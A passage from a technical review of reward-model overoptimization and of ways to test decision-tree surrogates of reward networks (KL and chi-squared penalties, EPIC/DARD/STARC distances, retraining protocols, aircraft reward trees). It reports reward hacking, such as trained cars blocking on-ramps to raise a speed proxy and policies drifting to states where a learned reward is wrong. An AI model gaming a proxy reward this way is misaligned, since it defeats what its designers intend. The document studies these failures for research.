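The best measurements of what optimization does to an imitation come from language models. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to reproduce the judgements of a larger one, optimized a policy against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. The small model (the *proxy*) corresponds to S and the large one (the *gold* model) to R. This closely resembles distillation into a tree, except that both models are neural networks and the proxies learned from comparisons instead of scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger because it simulates human preferences, which are too complex for any finite network to capture. A tree is similarly limited when it imitates a network.

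The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to prompts, and the gold model marked the better response in each pair. The data consisted of 100,000 of these comparisons, with 10 percent held out. One form of optimization was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

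Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. This is the average logarithm of the ratio in the coverage bound when the logged data are the initial policy's responses. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The ratio can't exceed n, because picking the response the proxy scores highest among n draws makes no response more than n times as likely. C is therefore at most 1,000 for best-of-1,000, the same ceiling as in the corridor.

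The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold score were

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where the initial policy scores 0. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted.

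The paper's appendix has a good example, the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Individual questions are noisy, though. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

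Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues attribute α largely to selection among noisy scores and β mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. That explanation fits the formula for noisy scores, under which the gold score cannot fall.

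One result supports held-out tests. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons had similar gold scores at n = 1,000, whether they reached that loss through size or data. But Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak, and the proxies were all networks of one family, so using held-out error to compare a tree with a network would go well beyond this result.

Later work mostly confirms the curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses rewards based on rubrics instead of a learned reward model. On medical questions outside the training domain, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar damage from direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons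 without a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found a clean law for the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 study could not. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy the fit had an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so it is less certain exactly how the peak grows than that it grows slowly.

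Aouad and colleagues explain the law with a model much like the 100 options above. The policy picks among responses whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and it knows only what M comparisons reveal. They prove that its gain over the initial policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. They conclude that K should grow like log(pM): a smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested this with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The gold scores they examined were also somewhat skewed, not normal.

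Other experiments changed the data while the policy trained. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds. In each, the latest policy wrote new responses, a gold model of 7 billion parameters compared them, and the researchers retrained the proxy (70 or 160 million parameters) before optimizing again. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, with most of the gain in the first three. Training each proxy on data from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest round. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant. The coverage bound would lead us to expect this, since each round adds the policy's own responses to μ, and the next policy then moves on to responses that are still rare.

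The gold score does not always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists four possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline. Which one occurs depends on whether the errors are related to the behaviour that optimization favours. The experiments show that such a relation is common when one language model imitates another, but they do not establish how often it occurs with trees. Unlike a neural student's output, a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the tree's error might level off once the policy has reached the highest leaf, as it does in the corridor, but no one appears to have measured this.

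### Keeping the policy near the logged data

All of this assumes the policy is free to visit states outside the logged data. Engineers can instead subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a *base policy*, such as the one that produced the log. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives how large the penalty should be. It calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. In states the base policy never visits, the two may differ by any amount. A surrogate with good logged fidelity fits this definition, with S as the proxy and R as the true reward.

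They prove that for any policy π that visits only states and actions with some probability under the base policy

(J_R(π) − J_R(base)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(J_S(π) − J_S(base)) / σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here J is the return per step, σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² is the average of d^π / d^base over the states π visits, minus 1. This χ² equals A − 1 from the squared bound when μ is the base policy's distribution. Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing J_S(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_S × √(1 − r²).

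In the corridor, with the log recording the base policy, r is 0.988 and λ is 0.062. The policy that walks to the far wall earns 0.99 per step under S and has √χ² = 31.6, so its penalized score is −0.98. The policy that stops at cell 7 earns 0.98 and has √χ² = 2.0, so its penalized score is 0.86. The penalty reverses the choice between them because cells 8 to 10 are rare in the log, and it does so without information about the −1 in those cells.

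Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' states apart, and trained agents in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for four of these environments.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | With χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
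| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, all four policies ended up worse than where they started. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. With the penalty, all four beat the base policy. But these results use the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Staying close to the base policy also limited improvement in the pandemic task, where the penalized policy recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved.

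The penalty works best when applied to the distribution of states a policy visits. Language model training usually penalizes differences in actions instead, measured by KL divergence. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet drove patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing action differences in that task failed to improve on the base policy. The state and action penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but χ² divergence still did slightly better than KL in the language task, possibly because it penalizes very large probability ratios between the policies much more heavily.

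Gao and colleagues had found less benefit from a KL penalty. In their experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty, so it acted like early stopping. They warned that this could depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues object that the guarantee behind the χ² penalty is weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the correlation. They train against that worst case and report better worst-case returns than the χ² method in five environments. Their guarantee also covers only policies that go where the reference policy has some probability of going.

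A policy trained on S with a strong penalty of this kind stays in states where S and R already agree, so its on-policy gap will be small even if S is badly wrong elsewhere. Rolling out this policy is the right test if S will only be used as a training signal with the same penalty. If people read the tree to learn what R rewards, the test should still use the unpenalized π_S.

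## Differences in reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Some differences between the surrogate S and the reward network R have no effect on an agent, however large they are. If S is exactly ten times R, the mean absolute error between them can be huge, but every policy's return is also ten times as large, so both models rank all policies in the same order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that small differences can also reverse the ranking. If one copy of a reward is multiplied by 0.001 and another by −0.001, the copies are nearly identical at every step but rank policies in opposite orders.

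*Pointwise agreement*, where S and R return nearly the same number for the same input, is different from *behavioural agreement*, where they rank policies the same way.

### Rescaling and shaping

Two kinds of change preserve the ranking of policies in any environment. *Positive rescaling* multiplies the reward by a constant greater than zero. *Potential shaping* takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state (the potential) and adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

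R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns extra for entering a state with a high potential and pays for leaving it. To see what this does to the return, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on through the sum. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes in its version of this derivation that the policy has no influence on the initial state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount.

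Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the returns under two rewards differ by the same constant on all trajectories from a given state, one reward is a shaped version of the other.

The identity that links the on-policy gap to return implies that the gap between R and a shaped copy of it is −(1 − γ) times the average of Φ(s₀) for every policy. The mean absolute error between them can vary with the policy and can be large.

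Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in all states. This leaves behaviour unchanged only if the task never ends. Jenner and Gleave note that in a task that ends, the potential of the final states has to be zero. A constant bonus per step then gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

In a fixed environment, reward can also be shifted among the states an action may lead to, as long as its expected value stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, replacing a reward of 4 for the first and 0 for the second with a reward of 2 for both changes no policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, and they cite a theorem that two rewards rank all policies alike in a fixed environment exactly when they differ by some combination of rescaling, shaping and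 redistribution. Rewards for transitions that can never happen don't matter either.

### An example with three states

At every step, an agent in one of three states, A, B or C, must move to one of the other two. R gives a reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for any other move. S adds potential-based shaping to R, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10, Φ(C) = 20 and γ = 0.9.

| Move | R | S | S − R |
|---|---|---|---|
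| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A to C | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B to C | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| C to A | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| C to B | 0 | −11 | −11 |

The two models differ by at least 8 at every step. A policy that starts in A and goes back and forth between A and C earns 1 per round trip under R and 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1 under S, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 in both cases. A policy that circles from A to B to C and back earns 0.9 per lap under R and 9 + 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 20 = 0.9 under S, for a return of 3.32 in both cases. S gives every policy a return 10 lower than R does when it starts in B, and 20 lower when it starts in C.

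For the policy that alternates between A and C, the mean absolute error is about 19, but the on-policy gap is zero. In the corridor, the logged error was only 0.004, but the policy trained on S went to the wrong end.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance to ignore rescaling and shaping, and used it to compare Mirage with the true reward. Computing it takes three steps.

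1. Remove shaping. Choose a distribution of states and a distribution of actions. Draw two states X and Y and an action U independently, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

   R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term but raises −R(s, U, Y) by the same amount, and the other terms cancel in the same way, so R and any shaped copy of it end up with the same values. Subtracting the mean of these new rewards and dividing by their standard deviation, both taken over a *coverage distribution* of transitions, removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of normalized rewards. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

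A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong model. If D is the EPIC distance between S and R, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret of π_S under R ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of R's rewards. K plays the same role as C in the coverage bound, with the coverage distribution in place of the logged data, and has to hold at every time step under both π_S and π_R.

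The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as D does, but its value is usually too large to be informative. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, K can be as high as 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 under uniform coverage. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound is then 640,000 times the size of R.

Skalse and colleagues add that ‖R‖₂ is the wrong quantity to compare regret with, because it can be large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. A regret that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ could then be as large as the whole gap between those two returns.

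EPIC still depends on which transitions the researcher samples. In the corridor, R depends only on the current cell, and the first step reduces to comparing R and S in the cell the agent enters. The distance is 0.08 if those cells are sampled as often as they appear in the log, and 0.76 if all eleven are sampled equally often. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, such as a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

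Broad coverage also has a drawback. The first step pairs states at random, so in the three-state example it needs rewards for staying put, which the agent cannot do. If S is a shaped copy of R on these moves as well, S returns 0, −1 and −2 for staying in A, B and C, and the EPIC distance is zero. If both models instead return 0 for all three, the distance rises to 0.34, with uniform distributions over the states and over the six possible moves, even though these rewards cannot affect any policy's return.

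### Distances that use only possible transitions

Comparing rewards on impossible transitions is a worse problem for neural networks, because their training data contain no such transitions and their outputs on them are close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample next states that can at least approximately follow the current one.

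EPIC and DARD, two measures of the distance between reward functions, were compared on a simulated robot arm by training policies on several rewards. The policy trained on a reward network learned from labels for single steps achieved a return of 82.3, while the policy trained on a network learned from preferences reached only 32.8. Using transitions from a random policy, EPIC wrongly placed the preference network closer to the true reward (0.165) than the network trained on step labels (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference network and 0.050 for the other. However, noise in the network can dominate DARD's result if all the transitions near a given state earn almost the same reward, as they do when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly.

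Skalse and colleagues object that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. They propose a family of distances, STARC, that also ignore redistribution. One version removes potential shaping by using the expected return from each state under a fixed policy, such as a random one, as the potential. They prove that, with finitely many states, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret and a large distance guarantees a large one, where regret is measured relative to the range between the best and worst policies. A large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large worst-case regret. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC, with the same normalization and final comparison in all three.

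STARC requires estimating those expected returns, which Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, say can take about as much computation as learning a policy. Sampling noise can also make the estimated distance inaccurate. In a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, though the exact distance is 0. The negated reward scored 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the shaped copy as closer to the true reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues offer a distance designed for small samples. They count at least 10,000 conceivable transitions in a 10 by 10 grid, of which an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400.

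A simpler alternative is to check whether two models rank whole trajectories in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and proves that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the compared trajectories share a distribution of start states. Otherwise the shift −Φ(s₀) differs between them and can reverse their order. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of training policies, which is impractical in its environments.

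### A network that computed the wrong thing

Michaud and colleagues found a case where two rewards led to the same behaviour without agreeing on every input. They compared a reward network with the known reward of a game, and no surrogate was involved. The goal appears in the top left or bottom right corner of an 11 by 11 grid, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. They fitted the network to this reward on transitions from an expert's rollouts. Gradients of the network's output showed that it depended mostly on the image after the move, although the true reward also depends on the image before the move, which shows where the goal was.

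They guessed that the network was returning 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule gives the correct reward on the expert's rollouts because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested the guess by editing the images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals in the image, the output was close to 0 even when the agent was covering one of them.

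Michaud and colleagues then trained a new policy on the network in a grid that always has two goals. The network's values were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But the network still gave its highest reward for reaching a goal, and the policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They also describe, but did not test, a change that would make the same network fail: adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The network would reward the agent for going to the object, and the true return would be 0.

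A learned reward can lead to the best policy even if it ranks other states wrongly. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a learned reward ranks the best state correctly but swaps the second-best and the worst. The agent goes to the best state when it can, but if that state becomes unreachable, it goes to the worst one.

### What to rule out first

It therefore makes sense to remove the differences that can't matter before testing whether the returns or the trained policies differ. Starting with the raw error would make the three-state surrogate look wrong, and starting with trained policies can also mislead. In a task with bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues found that agents trained on the true reward earned an average return of 9.6, while agents trained on a shaped copy earned 12.0, both measured by the true reward. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but shaping can make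 those policies easier or harder to find.

Whether a difference in reward changes behaviour depends on how the agent uses the reward. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent discounts with the same γ as the shaping term. Rescaling the reward does not affect an agent that only maximizes return, but it does affect one that is penalized for departing from a base policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The regret bounds in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore include a term for a mismatched temperature, which sets how strongly the policy favours high rewards.

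One objection to removing any differences is that a surrogate offered as an explanation of R should reproduce R's numbers. A tree that ranks policies correctly could still misrepresent how the network scores a particular state. This matters if people use single scores, for instance to raise an alarm below some threshold, or if engineers plan to add R to another reward, because the relative scale determines which one dominates. It also matters if the purpose is to find out what the network responds to. A surrogate that gave a reward of 1 for covering a goal would have agreed with the gridworld network on the expert's rollouts, but would not have shown the network's actual rule. The ranking of policies is enough, though, to predict what an agent trained on R will do in a known environment.

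A tree fitted directly to R's outputs is trained to match them, so its errors are unlikely to form a pure shaping term. Shaping is more useful for getting a readable tree. Jenner and Gleave search for the potential Φ that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to zero. In a grid with a single rewarded square, they added shaping that made the reward hard to read, and their method recovered something close to the original. When they applied it to a network trained on preferences, the result was still noisy, which they took as a sign of real errors in the network. A surrogate fitted to the simplified reward would differ from R at almost every step, but Φ is known, so anyone who needs R's values can subtract the shaping term.

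## Measuring agreement on the rollouts of trained policies

A researcher can measure the on-policy gap directly by training one policy on the reward network R and another on its surrogate S, then scoring every step of both policies' rollouts with both R and S. No published study appears to have done this with a surrogate distilled from a reward network, so the evidence comes from closely related experiments.

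### A protocol

1. Freeze R and S, so that no weight, threshold or leaf value changes after this point.
2. Train several policies from scratch on R and the same number on S. Use the same algorithm, settings and number of steps for all of them, and change only the random seed.
3. Save a checkpoint of every policy at regular intervals, starting with the untrained one.
4. Run each checkpoint in the environment without further learning. At every step, record the state, the action and the outputs of R and S. In a synthetic task, record the ground-truth reward too.
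5. For each checkpoint, compute the return under each model, the on-policy gap and the mean absolute error.
6. Plot these numbers against training steps, with one line per seed.

The frozen S should be the version people will read. Some methods train a soft tree, which blends its branches, and then harden it into one that uses yes-or-no tests. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) warns that this conversion sometimes changes a policy tree's performance by a large amount. Hardening a soft reward tree such as Kalra and Brown's could have a similar effect, and rollouts scored with the soft version would then not test the hard one.

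Good values for the learning rate and other settings depend on the scale of the reward, so McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, rescale the reward while the agent trains. Some algorithms, including the soft actor-critic method they use, also reward the agent for acting randomly, so a smaller learned reward produces a more random policy. Because a tree's leaves are averages, its outputs usually vary less than the network's. Without rescaling during training, π_S and π_R could differ for that reason alone. The scores in step 4 should be the raw outputs, since rescaling the two models' outputs separately would add another difference.

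The identity linking the gap to return is discounted, so step t needs a weight of γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a state at step 500 counts for 0.7 percent as much as the starting state. An unweighted average over all steps measures how far the models differ in the long run, which is also worth reporting when episodes are long.

In the corridor from earlier, an untrained policy that picks each of its three moves with equal probability averages 0.14 per step under S and 0.02 under R in the long run, a gap of 0.12. Training on S raises the gap to 1.99, and training on R lowers it to −0.01. On the plot, the two curves would start together and move apart. If π_S's gap is still growing at the last checkpoint, its final value depends on when training stopped, and a longer run would probably give a larger gap.

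### Reading the four returns

Two trained policies and two models give four returns. These are the corridor's, as long-run averages per step:

| Policy | Scored by R | Scored by S |
|---|---|---|
| π_R | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| π_S | −0.997 | 0.990 |

The regret of π_S is 1.985, the drop down the left column. If training on S found the best policy for S, the bound given earlier limits this regret to the sum of the differences between the two columns, 0.010 + 1.987 = 1.997.

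Nearly all of the loss here comes from the bottom row, but loss can also come from the top row. Suppose that R is 1 in cells 6 to 10 and, as in the earlier variant, 3 in cell 0, which the log almost never contains. π_S then goes to the far wall and has a gap of zero, but it loses 2 per step because π_R earns 3 per step in cell 0. An engineer who looked only at π_S's rollouts would see no disagreement and miss this loss.

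The right column also helps detect poor training. If π_R scores higher than π_S under S, then training on S did not find the best policy under S, and part of the regret comes from the training rather than the surrogate.

If π_S scores higher than π_R under R, then training on R did not find the best policy for R. S may be easier to learn from, as the shaped reward was in the bouncing-balls task. The measured regret is then negative, although the true regret, relative to the best possible policy for R, cannot be negative.

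### How many rollouts, and how many seeds

Suppose S is badly wrong in a region that a policy visits once in a thousand steps. If the visits are independent, the chance that n steps include no visit is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 steps, or 15 rollouts of 200 steps each.

Visits usually come in clusters, though. If a rollout that enters the region stays there for 50 steps, and the region takes up one step in a thousand, then only one rollout in 250 enters it. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one visit then requires about 750 rollouts. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the probability that a single rollout enters the region. Measuring the size of the error requires ten times as many, if thirty visits would give a usable average.

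Whether the region is worth finding depends on the size of the error there. An error of 1.99 in one step out of a thousand adds only 0.002 to the average gap per step. But if R gives −1,000 for a crash and S gives no penalty, the same region adds 1.

More rollouts of one policy give no information about the policies that other seeds would have produced. If one training run in five finds a way to exploit S, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and 14 runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Fitting S also adds variation, because a different log or random split gives a different tree. McKinney and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for networks by learning the reward ten times and training five new agents on each one.

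Averages over seeds can hide failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a test in which the agent trains on a frozen reward model. Its plots show the model's predicted return next to the true return, much as in step 6. In the Ant task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot, on average these agents matched those trained on the true reward, but three of the ten seeds ended below the worst seed trained on the true reward.

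### Reward trees in an aircraft simulator

Bewley and colleagues ran the largest test of readable reward models on the behaviour they produce. They learned their trees from preferences rather than distilling them from a network, so the results show how well a small tree works as a training signal but don't measure how faithfully a tree copies R.

The agent flies a simulated jet relative to a second one. In the Follow task, it must turn and fly in formation with a jet that moves in a straight line. In Chase, it must stay close behind a jet that turns at random, without dropping too low. In Land, the second jet marks the ideal landing position on a runway. Episodes last at most 20 steps (25 in Land) of about a second each. Each step has 30 features.

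A program with a known reward formula replaced the human judge. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* gives the formulas. The simplest is the one for Follow:

R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × misalignment of the two jets' upward axes)

The Chase formula has four terms, including a penalty of 100 for flying below an altitude of 50, and the Land formula has 15.

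After each episode, the program compared the new trajectory with some earlier ones, and the researchers refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. They stopped at 1,000 comparisons and 200 trajectories, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agent was a planner that used a learned model of the jets' motion. At every step it searched for the sequence of actions with the highest reward and carried out only the first action. This makes the experiment closer to a retraining test than most, because the agent optimizes the current reward model at each step and no policy network carries over from earlier versions.

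The researchers compared neural networks to trees grown with two different rules. The standard CART rule chooses splits based on the variance of the rewards, and the other rule chooses them based on the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong (the 0-1 loss).

They measured the result with a regret ratio, which is the loss in true return from planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, divided by the loss from acting at random. For example, if planning with the true reward earns −100, planning with the tree −220, and a random policy −1,100, the ratio is 120 / 1,000 = 0.12. The table shows the median over the ten repeats, with the best in brackets.

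| Task | Network | Tree, 0-1 splits | Tree, variance splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The median tree did worse than the median network on every task, by 4 to 12 percentage points with 0-1 splits and by up to 28 with variance splits. Negative ratios mean the learned reward led to better flying than the true reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may contain helpful shaping.

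On Follow and Land, two of the three tasks, the trees with 0-1 splits predicted the judge's preferences better than the networks did but led to worse flying. Ranking the models by how well they fit the labels would have put them in the wrong order on both tasks. These were the labels used for fitting, so the result doesn't concern held-out accuracy. The likely reason is that a planner needs a reward that distinguishes good actions from slightly better ones at every step, while a comparison only tests the total over a whole trajectory.

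The variance rule also matters for distillation, since it is the default way to fit a tree to a network's outputs. It gave the worse median on all three tasks. This result may not carry over to distilled trees, because R supplies them with a label for every step, which these trees lacked.

The trees did worst relative to the networks on Follow, which has the simplest reward. That reward is linear, and small trees approximate linear functions poorly. Bewley and colleagues see the gap shrink as the true reward becomes more complicated, but say this trend needs further experiments. If it holds, a formula might be a better surrogate than a tree when R is nearly linear.

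Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 trajectories for the best repeat of each model. On Follow, flights with the 0-1 tree looked almost the same as flights with the network, although the tree's regret ratio was clearly higher. With the variance tree, some flights never reached the target position. On Chase, the 0-1 tree kept the jet just above the altitude limit, and only eight of the 500 flights dropped below it. At that rate, someone who watched 20 flights would have a 72 percent chance of seeing no violation.

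Neither the trees nor the networks lost much with only a quarter of the comparisons or trajectories, and both tolerated a judge that gave wrong answers about 20 percent of the time. The trees' disadvantage tended to shrink as conditions got harder. Kalra and Brown likewise report that policies trained on their soft reward trees often perform about as well as policies trained on neural rewards.

### Retraining on frozen reward networks

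Researchers usually judge a reward network by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues call this agent the *sampler*, because its rollouts supply the trajectories for comparison. In their retraining test, they freeze the network and train a new agent, the *relearner*, from random initial weights. They note that the same test appeared in a half-page experiment on Atari games in 2018. If the sampler plays well and the relearner does not, the reward network was only good enough to guide the sampler through its own course of training.

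The researchers ran the test in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running fast and loses a little for large movements. Each reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, labeled using the true reward. The researchers varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward networks and five relearners on each network.

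With a larger budget, the sampler earned more true reward but the relearners earned less. A team that looked only at the sampler would have picked the largest budget, which produced the worst reward networks for training other policies.

McKinney and colleagues think the training data explain this. A sampler with 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of the segments in the comparisons show good running. In the 1-million-step run they examined, the segments covered poor, middling and good running more evenly. A network trained mainly on good running learns little about the steps between falling over and running, which is where a new agent begins. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by changing the data directly.

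The same problem could affect a distilled tree, perhaps more severely. If the log consists mostly of skilled behaviour, a size-limited tree will tend to use its splits there, and all the states reached by unskilled behaviour may end up in one leaf. A new agent that starts in that leaf gets the same reward whatever it does. π_S would then stay near its starting point, with a small on-policy gap but a large regret, and the error would be visible only on the rollouts of π_R.

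The second experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where a wall with a narrow doorway separates an "inside" half, where the agent earns reward, from an "outside" half. The grid is small enough to compute a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward, so unstable training can't explain a failure. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside half, and the network gave some cells there a high reward by accident. A policy that maximizes the learned reward goes to such a cell if the cell's reward is higher than that of any cell inside.

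Averaging five networks removed the failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers did about as well as before. The networks make different mistakes outside, so averaging shrinks a false peak that appears in only one of them. The true reward inside appears in all five, so averaging preserves it.

A larger budget is not always harmful. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid with one rewarded corner, the EPIC distance between the learned and the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps, but the relearners did not get worse. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their true rewards are simple, and that the remedies that worked here, using ensembles and training the sampler less, may not work at a larger scale.

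Other retraining tests gave mixed results. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) compares ordinary reward networks with dynamics-aware ones, which are trained to account for how the environment changes from step to step. On a walking task with a two-legged robot, new agents usually did slightly worse than the agents that had trained alongside the network. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the transitions in the training data. On a task with a four-legged robot, new agents trained on the dynamics-aware networks did better than the original agents at some amounts of feedback. With ordinary networks, the new agents did worse, equally well or better, depending on the amount of feedback.

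In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by contrast, agents trained on a frozen reward model matched agents trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah. These agents did not start again from scratch, which makes the test easier. In the robot tasks, the researchers also froze the reward model when the agent stopped exploring at random, so its training data should have covered a wide range of clumsy behaviour, as McKinney and colleagues' explanation would call for. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

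### Distilled policies in control

Researchers can test a tree distilled from a policy without retraining, by running the agent with it and comparing its return with the original policy's. Several recent papers do this. These trees make errors in actions, not rewards, so the results apply to reward surrogates only by analogy.

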